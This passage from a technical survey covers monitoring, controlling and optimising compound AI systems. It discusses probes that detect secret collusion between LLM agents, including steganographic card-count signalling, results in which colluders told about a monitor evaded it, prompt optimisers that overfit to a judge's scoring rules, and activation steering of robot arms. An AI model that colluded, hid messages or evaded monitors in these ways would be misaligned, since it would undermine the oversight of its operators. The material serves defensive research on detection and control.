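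The choice between the sum and the maximum also arises when combining warnings from several components. In the simplest arrangement, described in *Second-Order Asymptotic Optimality in Multisensor Sequential Change Detection* (2014), each component runs its own CUSUM and the first alarm counts for the whole system. Engineers can instead add the CUSUM values. In simulations with ten sensors, *Sequential Detection of a Temporary Change in Multivariate Time Series* (2021) found that the maximum detected a fault faster when it affected one or two sensors, and the sum was faster when it affected three or more.

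Rose and colleagues propose a test that limits false alarms over a whole run, however long it lasts. A formula converts each step's p-value into a factor that averages 1 when nothing is wrong, and the monitor multiplies these factors together. If the monitor raises an alarm when the product reaches 100, at most 1% of normal runs will trigger a false alarm. This guarantee makes detection slower. A p-value of 0.01 becomes a factor of only 4.5, so three such steps in a row give a product of 88, which is too low to raise an alarm. The guarantee also requires each p-value to be valid given the earlier steps, which is doubtful when all the scores depend on the same growing conversation. The researchers leave testing the method to future work.

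### One probe for each agent

Secret collusion is a hard test for combined monitoring because each message can look harmless on its own. Rose and colleagues developed HELIOS, a framework that applies a linear probe to each agent's activations and combines the scores into one statistic for the group. They tested it on their own three-tier benchmark, NARCBench.

In the core tier, four copies of a language model form a committee that chooses between two options, such as which of two patients should receive a liver. In half of the 100 runs, two agents receive a secret instruction to promote the worse option and a private channel for planning. The researchers kept the 36 collusion runs in which both agents voted for that option and showed signs of coordination. The transfer tier covers six other kinds of work, including code review and news writing. The steganographic tier, named after the practice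 of hiding messages in ordinary text, consists of blackjack games. One player counts cards and signals the count to a partner through casual table talk, using a code they invent before each game.

The researchers trained the probes on the core tier only, then compared five group statistics:

- Peak Suspicion is the highest agent score.
- Deception Split is the average of the two highest scores minus the average of the other two.
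- Asymmetry Probe is a classifier that uses the scores' average, variance and range together with the Deception Split.
- Sorted Concatenation orders the agents by score, joins their activation vectors and classifies the result.
- Activation Alignment is the average cosine similarity between pairs of agents' activations.

Peak Suspicion and Deception Split are generalized likelihood ratio tests (GLRTs) under particular assumptions. Peak Suspicion assumes that one agent's score rises from a known normal level, while Deception Split assumes that two agents' scores rise equally from an unknown normal level. Deception Split is 0 for the scores (1.5, 1.5, 1.5, 1.5), so it does not respond to a harmless change that affects every agent equally, but it would also miss collusion by the whole committee.

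The table gives the lowest and highest AUROC among the five statistics.

| Model | Core | Transfer | Best statistic on transfer | Steganographic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.97–1.00 | 0.73–0.93 | Asymmetry Probe | 0.99–1.00 |
| Qwen3 32B | 1.00 | 0.48–0.88 | Deception Split | 0.99–1.00 |
| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 0.95–1.00 | 0.58–0.86 | Asymmetry Probe | 0.76–1.00 |
| GPT-OSS 20B | 0.91–1.00 | 0.56–0.72 | Activation Alignment | 0.40–0.99 |

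No statistic was best in every case. Activation Alignment was the worst on the transfer tier for three models and the best for GPT-OSS. However, the GPT-OSS figure covers only three of the six kinds of work, because the other three produced no usable collusion runs. A team that chose its statistic after seeing these results would overestimate how well it would perform on a new task.

Group size matters too. When the number of Qwen3 agents rose from four to eight, with two colluders in both cases, Peak Suspicion fell from 0.84 to 0.51 on the transfer tier but stayed at 1.00 on the blackjack games.

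The blackjack result is the best argument for reading activations, because language models that read only the table talk did poorly. After seeing examples from the core tier, Claude Sonnet 5 identified 11 of the 20 collusive games with no false alarms. It identified all 20 without false alarms only when the researchers described the card-counting threat and showed it examples of such games.

The probes did much worse at detecting collusion when nobody had told the agents to collude. In one environment, two agents review each other's work. A software fault prevents them from sending enough information for a proper check, but they sometimes approve the work anyway. Sorted Concatenation reached an AUROC of 0.73 and Activation Alignment 0.64, while the other three statistics were at chance. Claude Sonnet 5 found open reasoning about collusion in only 2 of the 229 rounds labelled collusive. Rose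 and colleagues acknowledge that some of these approvals may have been poor judgment, so mislabelled rounds may explain part of the weak result.

All agents in a NARCBench run use the same model and none has tools, so the benchmark tests the easier case, in which the scores already share a scale.

### What AUROC leaves out

An operator has to choose a threshold, and AUROC does not show how well a detector performs at that threshold. On the transfer tier, Deception Split had an AUROC of 0.92 for Llama but caught only 38% of collusion runs at a 1% false-positive rate. This is about what one should expect if the scores of normal and collusive runs are normally distributed with equal spread. An AUROC of 0.92 then means that their averages are two standard deviations apart, so 37% of collusive runs score above the threshold that gives a 1% false-positive rate.

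Even the 38% is uncertain, because the transfer tier has only 36 normal runs. One false alarm among them is a rate of 2.8%, and a threshold that produces none could still have a true false-alarm rate as high as 8%.

Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, used a larger set of 1,000 collusion attempts and 1,900 normal episodes, with committees of three to eight Qwen3-14B agents. They found that a threshold can fail after a change that hardly affects the ranking. When they applied a probe and threshold from the committee task to code review, the AUROC was 0.994, but the threshold meant to give 1% false alarms gave 2.5%. In another test, they fine-tuned some agents to pursue a collusive goal without any instruction. The probe separated these agents from others with an AUROC of 0.995, but at the old threshold it also flagged 21% of runs with agents given honest fine-tuning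 and 28% of runs with the original model.

A monitor's scores can also fall when agents try to evade it. Mohsin and Rahman told the agents about the monitor and told the colluders to evade it, and the share of attempts caught at a fixed threshold dropped from 87% to 55%. Resetting the threshold recovered much of the loss.

Their most serious objection is that a probe could score well by recognising a secret instruction instead of collusion. In NARCBench, every colluder whose activations the probe learned from had received such an instruction, and no honest agent had. Rose and colleagues found that a probe trained to separate two random halves of the honest agents stayed near chance, but neither half had the instruction, so this check does not address the problem.

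Mohsin and Rahman added agents that received the same instruction as the colluders but refused it. A probe trained by the NARCBench method could not tell colluders from these refusers (AUROC 0.46), and at a 1% false-positive rate it caught only 6% of collusion attempts before the vote. When they added refusers and other honest agents with private instructions to the training data, the probe caught 86%. Even this probe relied mainly on the prompt. When they removed the instruction and private messages from the context, its AUROC for separating colluders from refusers fell from 1.00 to 0.61, though part of the fall may have occurred because the edited context was unlike the training data. A probe trained on agents that had the same prompt and chose for themselves whether to collude caught 45% of attempts.

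How the scores were combined made less difference. With the better-trained probe, using the highest agent score caught 86% of attempts, while two rules that searched over groups of every size caught 85% and 76%. The search was more useful for identifying the colluders, which one of these rules did almost exactly without knowing how many there were. Most of that success again came from recognising which agents had received the instruction. A team with a poor group monitor should therefore examine its individual sensors before trying a more elaborate statistic.

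A probe that detects secret instructions can still be useful if an attacker might have planted such instructions where the operator cannot see them, but it would be a poor basis for accusing an agent that had refused to follow them.

### Combining reasons instead of scores

A combined score can show that something is wrong, but a car must also determine which of its sensors to trust. Gilpin (2020) proposed an architecture for this, called Anomaly Detection through Explanations, in a doctoral thesis at MIT. Each subsystem has a "reasonableness monitor", which checks the subsystem's output against rules and commonsense facts and gives symbolic reasons for accepting or doubting it. A program called the synthesiser then reconciles the subsystems. *Explaining Multimodal Errors in Autonomous Vehicles* describes how the synthesiser uses a priority hierarchy when their decisions conflict.

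Gilpin illustrates the method with the crash of March 2018 in Tempe, Arizona, in which an Uber test car killed a pedestrian. The reconstruction starts about six seconds before the impact:

1. The vision system's label for the pedestrian keeps changing between a vehicle, a bicycle and an unknown object. Its monitor finds this inconsistent.
2. The lidar, which measures distances with laser pulses, reports a large moving object in the same place. Its monitor accepts this as a good reason to avoid the object.
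3. A third subsystem, which handles driving tactics, contributes the fact that the car is moving too fast to stop suddenly.
4. The synthesiser discounts the vision system, trusts the lidar and recommends that the car veer and slow down.

The synthesiser also produces an argument tree, which links the recommendation to the reasons for it. An engineer can trace a decision back through the tree or ask what the system would have recommended if one of the reasons had been different. *Accountability Layers* (Gilpin, 2023) explains that this is possible because the subsystems describe their outputs in the same symbolic language.

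If the system had instead used the sum or maximum of anomaly scores, the flickering labels might have given vision a high score while the lidar's score stayed normal, and the system would have raised a warning about vision. But the decision to veer depends on what the lidar reported, which an anomaly score does not contain. A system could use both methods, with a calibrated statistic to decide when to raise an alarm and symbolic rules to decide how to respond.

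The synthesiser can resolve a conflict between components only if somebody has written a rule that covers it. For example, it would need a rule for the case where the lidar consistently detects a cloud of steam as a solid object while the vision system consistently and correctly reports an empty road. The reasons also concern whether an output is plausible, not how the neural network arrived at it, so a network that consistently gives a plausible but wrong output would pass.

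The Tempe example applies the method to a crash whose causes were already known, so it cannot show that the architecture would have prevented the crash. Gilpin also used the architecture to find incorrect labels in data from semi-autonomous vehicles and to reconcile conflicts in simulated driving scenarios. The simulated scenarios are a limited test because their designers choose the anomalies. *System-wide Monitoring Architectures with Explanations*, Gilpin's summary of the work, discusses how hard these systems are to evaluate and argues for tasks that a person and a machine can complete together only if the explanations are useful. In 2023, Gilpin described extending the architecture to other kinds of embodied agents as ongoing work.

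## How can a system be steered through its prompts, routing and rules?

When a monitor finds a problem, engineers can use the controls in the table to change what the system does without access to its activations. The examples are for an invented assistant that answers customers' questions and pays refunds.

| Control | Example | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | "Answer only from the documents supplied" | The model may not follow it |
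| Routing | Tax questions go to a stronger model | The router may misclassify a question |
| Retrieval settings | Ten passages instead of five | The model may rely on the wrong passage |
| Grammar | The reply must be "pay", "refuse" or "refer" | The choice may be wrong |
| Permission rule | No refund over €200 without a person's approval | A €150 refund may be undeserved |

A prompt only makes some outputs more likely. Ordinary code enforces grammars and permission rules, so they apply whatever the model writes.

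A permission rule applies after the model writes a tool call and before any software runs it. A program checks the tool, its arguments and the user's identity against a list of rules, then runs the call, blocks it or asks a person. A limit of €200 per refund would still let the assistant pay €1,000 in five calls, so the program also has to track totals. Rules can also depend on what the assistant has read. For example, requiring approval for every refund after the assistant has opened an outside web page would limit the damage from instructions planted there, but would make more work for staff. A later section covers supervisors with provable guarantees.

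The best routing choice for one component can depend on the others. *One Size Does Not Fit All!* (2026) studies systems that choose a retriever and a language model for each question. On MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several documents, increasing the language model's reasoning effort improved exact-match scores by 7% with a weak retriever and 16.9% with a strong one.

### Constrained decoding

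Constrained decoding forces a language model's output to follow a format. It has four steps:

1. Engineers define the permitted outputs with a grammar or a schema, and software compiles the definition into a form it can check quickly. *Constrained Decoding Eliminates Structural Failures in Small LLMs* (2026) compares a tool that builds a finite-state machine with one that builds a bitmask, which marks each token as allowed or forbidden.
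2. The model computes a probability for every possible next token.
3. Software sets the probability to zero for any token that would make a permitted output impossible to complete.
4. Software picks one of the remaining tokens, adds it to the text and returns to step 2 until the output is complete.

*ChopChop* (2025) calls such a method sound if every string it produces satisfies the constraint, and complete if it can produce every permitted string. A length limit can still cut the text off and leave an invalid fragment.

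Even a sound method of restricting a model's replies can change which answer it gives. Suppose the permitted replies about an invoice are "approve" and "refer". Without the constraint, the model would write "appears unsigned" 50% of the time, "refer" 10% and "approve" 1%. If "appears" and "approve" both begin with the token "app", that token has a probability of 51%, against 10% for "ref". After software removes all other tokens, "app" has an 84% chance of being next, and only "rove" can follow it. The system therefore approves the invoice 84% of the time, although the model was ten times as likely to write "refer" as "approve". Listing the permitted replies in the prompt makes this less likely, because the model then rarely starts any other reply.

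A rigid schema can also leave a model no room to work out its answer. *The Constraint Tax* (2026) warns that this affects small models most and can produce wrong answers in a valid format. *Thinking Before Constraining* (2026) lets the model reason freely and constrains only the final part of its output, but in some arithmetic problems the wrong value still ended up in the answer field. Schemas can also be too narrow. *Constrained Decoding* (2026) points out that if engineers accept JSON inside a Markdown code fence as correct, the schema has to allow the fence, or the software will block those answers. Teams should therefore measure valid format and correct content separately.

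### Optimising for a score measured at the end

Wu, Sarthi and colleagues (2025), in *Optimas*, state the problem of choosing settings for a whole system as

v* = argmax over v of E[R(x, f(x; v))]

Here v = (v₁, …, v_K) contains the settings of all K components, f(x; v) is the system's output for input x, R is the score of that output, and E is the average over inputs. A setting can be a prompt, a choice of model or a number of passages. Some components have no gradient to guide the choice of setting. Trying every combination is rarely practical, since five components with ten settings each have 100,000 combinations.

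Engineers could instead improve each component by its own measure, but improving one component can make the whole system worse. Suppose a retriever finds the right passage for 70% of questions, and the language model answers correctly 90% of the time when it has that passage and never without it. The system is right 63% of the time (0.70 × 0.90). An engineer then makes the retriever return more passages, and it finds the right one for 85% of questions. The extra passages distract the model, and its accuracy when it has the right passage falls to 70%. The system is now right about 60% of the time (0.85 × 0.70). The change would have helped only if the model's accuracy had stayed above about 74%.

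Measuring the final score after each change would catch this mistake, but it could also miss a better combination. Suppose a new prompt gives the model an accuracy of 0.80 with many passages and 0.88 with few. Changing only the prompt lowers the system's score from 0.63 to 0.62, and changing only the retriever lowers it to 0.60, but changing both raises it to 0.68. A search that changes one component at a time and keeps only improvements would reject both changes and stay at 0.63.

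Differences of this size are also hard to measure. Engineers would need about 3,000 questions for each version to have an 80% chance of detecting the fall from 0.63 to 0.595 at the usual 5% significance level. They would need fewer if both versions answered the same questions.

Gains that don't add up seem to occur in real systems too. In *Retrieval Augmented Generation Compositionality* (2026), the separate gains from four changes totaled 0.255 on a measure of ranking quality, but the best combined system gained only 0.071. According to the paper, this system didn't contain exactly the same changes, so the comparison is not a controlled test.

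### How four methods assign credit

An optimiser has to work out which component's settings raised or lowered the final score. In the DSPy toolkit, developers write a system as a program of language-model modules, and an optimiser chooses the prompts. DSPy's MIPROv2 optimiser drafts instructions and collects worked examples for each module. It then searches for the best combination using Bayesian optimisation (*PrefPO*, 2026), which fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to choose what to try next. The optimiser rates an instruction highly if the combinations that contain it score well.

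*GEPA* (Agrawal, Tan and colleagues, 2025) tested MIPROv2 with GPT-4.1 mini on HotpotQA, whose questions require facts from several documents. The score rose from 38% to 58% when MIPROv2 chose both instructions and examples, but stayed at 38% when it chose only instructions. On PUPA, a test of protecting private information, choosing only instructions scored 92%, compared with 83% for choosing both.

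*TextGrad* (Yuksekgonul, Bianchi and colleagues, 2024) uses written criticism to judge how each component contributed to a system's output. As *Compound AI Systems Optimization* (2025) describes the method, one language model criticises the final output, another turns the criticism into suggestions for each component, and a third rewrites the components' prompts. If an answer names the wrong city, for example, the suggestion for the search component might be to include the country in its query. The method treats these suggestions as "textual gradients".

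Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, tested that comparison by putting wrong answers in the training data, which should have made the prompts worse if the criticism worked like a gradient. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, they found no significant drop in accuracy on any of three reasoning tasks, though the tests could have missed moderate drops. They think the optimised prompts mostly improve format and add general advice, such as reasoning step by step. The tasks used a single prompt, so the experiment doesn't show how well the criticism finds a faulty component.

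Results conflict on whether TextGrad improves larger systems. Agrawal and colleagues report that it raised the HotpotQA score from 38.0 to 62.3 with GPT-4.1 mini, while Wu and colleagues report a fall from 33.8 to 24.9 with the older GPT-4o mini. The two groups also tested different systems. The TextGrad and DSPy figures in *Textual Equilibrium Propagation for Deep Compound AI Systems* (2026), including the 24.9, match those of Wu and colleagues to the last decimal, so they don't count as a replication.

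GEPA, short for Genetic-Pareto, works on a pool of candidates, each of which is a full set of prompts for the system:

1. It picks a candidate and runs it on a few training tasks.
2. It chooses one module, taking the modules in turn. A language model reads that module's trace, the score and any written feedback, such as a compiler's error message, and rewrites the module's prompt.
3. If the new version does better on the same tasks, GEPA adds it to the pool and scores it on a validation set.
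4. For the next round, it favours candidates that have the best score on many individual validation tasks. A candidate with a low average can survive if it is the best at something.

When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the candidate with the best average score. Across six benchmarks with GPT-4.1 mini, it raised the average score from 53.0 to 65.2, compared with 58.7 for MIPROv2 and 59.1 for TextGrad. How GEPA chooses which candidate to continue from seems to matter. On four benchmarks with the smaller Qwen3 8B, it gained 12.4 points, but only 6.1 when it always continued from the candidate with the best average.

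Optimas trains a local reward r_k for each component k, a score for that component's output that should rise and fall with the final score. To collect training data, software runs the system as far as component k and samples two outputs. It then finishes the run several times from each and labels the output with the higher average final score y⁺ and the other y⁻. Training minimises

L = −log σ(r_k(x_k, y⁺) − r_k(x_k, y⁻))

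where x_k is the component's input and σ is the sigmoid function. Each component can then improve against its own reward by a suitable method, such as prompt search or reinforcement learning. Optimas keeps a change only if the final score also rises on a small validation set, and then updates the rewards, because a new component changes what its neighbours should produce.

| Task | Test examples | Unoptimised | TextGrad | DSPy | Optimas |
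|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Product recommendation | 99 | 21.2 | 20.9 | 18.2 | 24.2 |
| Medical questions | 500 | 57.5 | 57.0 | 60.3 | 69.1 |
| Biomedical search | 96 | 40.7 | 41.3 | 41.4 | 50.5 |
| HotpotQA | 100 | 33.8 | 24.9 | 44.9 | 50.5 |
| Code generation | 70 | 36.7 | 35.7 | 33.8 | 38.9 |

Optimas was the only method that improved all five systems, but its gain in product recommendation was three more correct answers. Wu and colleagues ran DSPy without worked examples, which may have lowered its scores. On the medical questions, a method that only chose a language model for each component scored 67.9, so most of the gain there probably came from routing. The systems mainly used models from 2024.

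The local rewards ranked the better of two outputs first 78% of the time on average, while GPT-4o, prompted as a judge, did no better than chance. However, Wu and colleagues prove only that, under certain conditions, Optimas reaches a point, like the 0.63 in the invented example, where no change to one component alone improves the result.

### Comparisons from 2026

In *Simplicity Goes Far*, Chen (2026) asked how much of GEPA's gain a much simpler method could achieve. The simpler method shows a language model a few random training examples, asks it to write a prompt, scores each prompt on validation questions and keeps the best one. It does not try to assign credit. The table shows averages over the same six benchmarks that GEPA's developers used. A rollout is one run of the system or one request for a new prompt.

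| Method | GPT-4.1 mini | Qwen3 8B | Average rollouts |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 50.20 | 51.08 | – |
| MIPROv2 | 56.85 | 57.57 | 3,936 |
| GEPA | 61.14 | 62.46 | 3,936 |
| Generate and select | 61.14 | 62.05 | 1,761 |

GEPA's gain held up, but with GPT-4.1 mini the simple method matched it on average using 55% fewer rollouts. GEPA was still six points better on HotpotQA, where reading a trace may help to show which search went wrong. The results come from single runs, and Chen gave the simple method a larger budget on one benchmark after it scored badly with a smaller one. With the smaller budget, the simple method's average with GPT-4.1 mini would have been 59.64.

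Other comparisons have no consistent winner. Of the nine tasks in *PrefPO*, the paper's own method came first on four, MIPROv2 on three and GEPA on two. In *SecureForge* (2026), GEPA was significantly better than MIPRO at reducing vulnerabilities in generated code.

Prompt optimisation may help stronger models less. Yang and Li (2026), in *Compile as Hypothesis*, found no significant improvement from four kinds of prompt optimiser on Qwen 3.8 Flash. They argue that a better prompt can fix formatting errors but can't supply missing knowledge or make up for a reply limit that is too short. Most of their tests had only 20 held-out examples, so the tests could have missed useful gains.

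*MAGE* (Singh, 2026) reports that GEPA lowered accuracy on arithmetic problems from 62.4% to 34.0% after training on 30 examples. This is weak evidence against GEPA, because Singh used a reimplementation and an old model, GPT-4o mini. The training and test sets were also probably not comparable, since the starting prompt scored about 33% on the training problems and 62% on the test problems.

### Overfitting to the final score

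An optimiser that tries many prompts will favour those that were lucky on the validation set. If 20 prompts each have a 50% chance of answering any question correctly, and each is tested on 30 questions, the best will score about 67% on average. In Chen's audit, a prompt that scored 96.7% in validation on IFBench, a test of following instructions, scored 51.5% on the test set. Luck alone can't explain a gap that large, so the validation questions were probably easier too.

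More validation doesn't help if the score is a poor guide. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (2026) describes a GEPA prompt for command-line tasks that grew from 5 to 195 lines and included fixes for named tasks and the exact strings that the checking program looked for. Yang and Li also found that when GEPA raised GPT-6's score on a financial task, the new prompt had partly reconstructed the judge's scoring rules, including a warning that violations would score zero. They attribute about a quarter of the gain to this. They give the total gain as 0.14, but the scores they report, 0.70 and 0.89, differ by 0.19.

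Teams can limit the problem by keeping a final test set out of the search and by checking the winning prompt for task names and scoring rules. They also need a second measure that the optimiser has no access to, such as people's ratings of a sample of answers.

### Retesting after replacing a component

The best settings for one component depend on the others. In the invented example, if a new language model kept an accuracy of 0.85 with many passages, the larger retrieval setting would give 0.72 and become the better choice, even though the retriever was the same.

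Evidence is mixed on whether prompts optimised for one model also help another. Agrawal and colleagues found that prompts optimised for Qwen3 8B raised GPT-4.1 mini's average score by 9 points. In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), prompts moved between 11 models lowered accuracy on a logical inference test by an average of 1.4 points. *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) found that the result depended on the pair of models. In one pair, a prompt from a weaker model raised DeepSeek V4 Pro's accuracy on chess puzzles from 14.5% to 17.6%.

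Optimising prompts again for the new model can also give misleading results. *When Your LLM Reaches End-of-Life* (2026) describes replacing Claude 3 Haiku with Nova 2 Lite in a working product. With prompts adapted using MIPROv2, the new model made fewer errors on the team's basic test set, partly because it declined to answer more often, but its accuracy fell on HotpotQA. The original prompt worked surprisingly well.

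*When the Model Retires* (2026) examined how open-source projects replace models. Projects that only prompted a model changed a median of 6 lines of code, while those with retrieval changed 155. Only 16% of replacements changed a test file. Developers may have run existing tests without editing them, but those tests may not cover the new model's mistakes.

To retest, engineers should run the old and new systems on the same questions and compare their final scores, costs and refusals. They should also try tool calls that the permission rules ought to block, since a new model may write its calls differently. If the new model divides text into different tokens, they also have to recompile the grammar.

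## Does steering activations inside one block control what the whole system does?

A steering vector changes the activations of one neural block, but other parts of the system also affect what the system does. In a robot, for example, a vision-language-action model takes in camera images and an instruction, such as "put the mug in the microwave", and outputs robot actions. An action decoder converts the model's activations into numbers, such as how far the gripper should move, and a controller turns those numbers into motor commands that move the arm. The next camera image shows the result, so the effects of steering become part of the model's next input.

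### Finding a direction and amplifying it

Each transformer layer has a feed-forward part, whose output is a sum over thousands of neurons:

FFN(x) = Σ_i m_i(x) v_i

Each neuron i has an activation m_i that depends on the input x and a value vector v_i that stays fixed after training. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) multiply each value vector by the model's output weights to get a score for every token in the vocabulary. If the highest-scoring tokens are "fast", "faster" and "quickly", they treat the vector as a direction for "fast". Unlike an SAE, this method needs no training data, which is scarce in robotics.

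Steering sets the activation of each neuron in a chosen group to a constant α. If neuron i had activation m_i and has output vector v_i, this adds (α − m_i)v_i to the layer's output, so the change is smaller when m_i was already close to α.

In simulation, the researchers steered OpenVLA, a 7-billion-parameter model, on ten long tasks from the LIBERO benchmark. The gripper moved 27.7% further on average when they amplified "fast" neurons than when they amplified "slow" ones. Effect sizes (Cohen's d, the difference between averages divided by the standard deviation) ranged from −0.09 to 1.42, and the negative value suggests that at least one comparison went slightly the wrong way. In another test, steering "up" neurons in the later half of the layers affected the gripper's position almost as much as steering those in all layers (0.086 compared with 0.098), while steering those in the first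 half had almost no effect (0.007).

The team then steered a smaller model, π0-FAST, on a physical UR5 arm. They first fine-tuned it on demonstrations that varied in height or speed, without mentioning either in the instructions. For each concept, they amplified six neurons and compared the results with no steering, six random neurons, and an extra word in the prompt, with ten runs per condition. Amplifying the "low" neurons produced the lowest lifts, and amplifying the "slow" neurons produced the smallest movements. Both had more effect than the extra word in the prompt. Random neurons made little difference. Amplifying the "high" or "fast" neurons also made little difference, perhaps because the model already moved high and fast by default.

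In the physical speed test, software computed an action for every condition at each step, but the robot executed only the unsteered one. The test therefore shows that the steered model would have commanded smaller movements from the same images, but not how a steered arm would have behaved once its own movements changed those images, or whether it would have finished the task.

### Which part of the model carries the action

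*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) compares five vision-language-action models in simulation and tests one on a robot. In some of these models, including π0.5, a vision-language network processes the images and instruction, and a separate network called the action expert generates the movements.

The researchers recorded a model's activations during one task and wrote them over its activations during another. In π0.5, they overwrote two layers of the action expert at every step. The arm's actions resembled the recorded task more than the assigned one in 99.6% of 1,968 episodes, and it succeeded at the assigned task in only 2.6%.

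On a physical UR10e arm, the method redirected the robot from one task to another in 26 of 26 runs, and in the reverse direction in 18 of 26. The robot never switched tasks without the recorded activations, and it switched once in 48 runs with random vectors of the same length. When the researchers moved the target object 10 to 15 cm, the arm went to the old position in all 50 runs and either picked up the wrong block or grasped nothing.

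Grant and colleagues conclude that the model has learned movements tied to fixed coordinates. However, the two overwritten layers are the last of the expert's 18, so the decoder receives recorded activations whatever the camera shows. The replay alone would send the arm to the old position. Without the intervention, the same model reached for the moved object. Better support for their conclusion comes from an earlier benchmark they cite, in which π0.5's success rate fell from over 90% to between 8% and 38% when objects changed position.

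The figures for other models depend on the measure. GR00T N1.5 followed the recorded task 57.0% of the time by one measure and 6.7% by another. In SmolVLA, overwriting the action expert redirected 78.6% of runs and usually made the arm reach for the wrong place. Overwriting the vision-language network redirected 25.6% of runs, and the arm mostly stalled.

A smaller change earlier in the model gave more useful control. The researchers replaced π0.5's instruction with meaningless filler and added one direction to its vision-language network. The robot then completed the intended task in 113 of 150 simulated runs. It completed 12 with filler alone, 6 with a random direction and 139 with the real instruction. The action expert still computed movements from the current images, so the arm could adjust to the scene. Similar edits worked in four of the five models. None of these tests included a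 competing instruction, so they don't show whether steering can override one.

### Instructions and features that have little effect

Grant and colleagues also removed the instruction without applying any steering. In one group of tasks, the objects in the scene mostly indicate what to do, while in the other, the same scene allows several goals.

| Model | Scene indicates the goal: success with instruction | Without | Several possible goals: success with instruction | Without |
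|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0.5 | 91.0% | 31.6% | 92.6% | 5.8% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 100% | 96.0% | 98.0% | 12.0% |
| X-VLA | 100% | 60.0% | 94.0% | 10.0% |
| GR00T N1.5 | 93.0% | 70.0% | 97.0% | 0.0% |

Language mattered much less when the scene indicated the goal, except in SmolVLA, which failed every task in the first group when given no instruction. When π0.5 was told not to do a task, it did the task anyway in 29 of 30 runs. Yet linear probes identified the type of prompt from the models' activations with over 99% accuracy. A monitor could therefore detect a prohibition correctly while the robot did the prohibited task.

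Removing a feature with a clear label may also have no effect. The researchers trained SAEs on the models' activations and removed features linked to concepts such as "open" or "bowl". Removing a single feature had no effect on success in 28% of concept-task pairs in SmolVLA and 92% in OpenVLA-OFT. In most layers of the action networks of π0.5 and GR00T, by contrast, at least 40% of removals lowered success by 50 percentage points or more. The effect also depended on how the features were chosen. On one group of π0.5 tasks, removing the features that best matched a concept left success at 93%, while removing those that best predicted movement lowered it by 14 points.

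Mitra, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Finetuning of Vision-Language-Action Models via Few-Shot Demonstrations*, used interpretability to choose which attention heads to fine-tune and tested the results on a physical Franka arm. This method changes the model's weights, so it is not steering in the sense used here.

### What the action decoder does to a change

The original OpenVLA divides the range of each action number into 256 bins and picks the bin with the highest score. Suppose a slow bin scores 2.5 and a fast bin scores 2.0. If steering adds 0.4 to the fast bin's score, the arm still moves slowly, but if it adds 0.6, the arm switches to the fast movement.

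Small errors can have large effects for the same reason. When Grant and colleagues replaced OpenVLA's activations with SAE reconstructions that captured 87% to 96% of the variance, the robot failed every task unless the replacement was in the last layer. With OpenVLA-OFT, which outputs continuous numbers, success was 99.2%. They attribute the difference to the bins and to OpenVLA choosing seven action tokens in sequence, so that one wrong choice affects the next. This explanation is plausible, although the two models also differ in other ways.

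Other decoders start from random noise and turn it into an action through a series of learned adjustments. Suppose that in a recorded run the noise was 0.2 and the adjustments added 0.3, giving an action of 0.5. If software reuses the recorded activations but the new noise is −0.4, the adjustments still add 0.3 and the action is −0.1. In general,

new action = recorded action + (new noise − recorded noise)

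Grant and colleagues ran into this problem on the physical arm, where it weakened the effect and made the gripper commands the wrong size. They fixed it by reusing the recorded noise as well. Inspecting only the activations would not have revealed the problem, because they were copied perfectly with or without the recorded noise.

### Why a fixed strength can spoil the task

A robot needs to behave differently at different moments. *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models* (Babu, Kotevska and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a robot putting a mug in a microwave. Steering activations to raise the arm helps it clear the edge, but if the steering strength stays the same, the arm keeps lifting and hits the top of the microwave.

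Speed is also difficult to steer because the models in the study choose each action from the current observation alone, while speed depends on how the arm's position changes over several steps. A neuron associated with the word "fast" can influence movements, but nothing in a single pass through the model measures the arm's speed.

Weak steering can also disrupt a task without producing the intended behaviour. Grant and colleagues mixed recorded activations from another task into π0.5's own. Without them, the robot completed its assigned task in 34 of 35 runs. At 25% recorded activations, it completed the task in 19 runs, but only 4 runs resembled the other task. At 50%, 34 runs resembled the other task.

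### Feedback from the measured movement

Feedback steering, also called closed-loop steering, adjusts the strength according to the gap between the target and the measured behaviour. Babu and colleagues use a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, a standard design in engineering. If c* is the target and c_t is the measured height or speed at step t, then

e_t = c* − c_t

α_t = K_P e_t + K_I Σ e_τ + K_D (e_t − e_{t−1})

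where the sum covers all steps τ up to t. The first term responds to the current gap, the second to gaps that persist, and the third to how quickly the gap is changing. The researchers set K_P = 4, K_I = 0.5 and K_D = 1, and kept α between 0 and 20.

Suppose the target height is 2.0 metres and the gripper is at 1.1 metres in the first step and 1.2 in the second. The gaps are 0.9 and 0.8, so the strength in the second step is 4 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 1.7 + 1 × (−0.1) = 3.95. This value then replaces the activation of each of the ten steered neurons.

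They also used reinforcement learning to train a second controller that sets a separate strength for each neuron. Its reward combined the steering goal with task success. The table gives the results for speed, averaged over four groups of LIBERO tasks, and the results for pick-and-place tasks from BridgeData V2. Both sets of tests ran in simulation.

| Steering | LIBERO speed (cm/s) | LIBERO success | BridgeData speed (cm/s) | BridgeData success |
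|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 14.2 | 71.4% | 16.9 | 40.0% |
| Fixed at 20 | 12.3 | 1.9% | 25.2 | 14.9% |
| PID | 14.3 | 72.5% | 18.9 | 45.8% |
| Learned controller | 14.2 | 76.1% | 21.4 | 48.9% |

Fixed steering caused most tasks to fail. On LIBERO, it raised the study's measure of peak speed but lowered the average. The feedback controllers preserved success but barely changed the average speed, which stayed far below the target of 30 cm/s. The height results were similar, with average heights within 3 cm of the unsteered ones. An intervention that barely changes behavior would also preserve success, so the LIBERO results are weak evidence for feedback steering.

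The BridgeData results are more encouraging. The learned controller achieved about half of the speed increase from fixed steering, and success rose instead of falling. However, the controller was trained separately for each task and rewarded for success, so some of the improvement may come from task-specific training.

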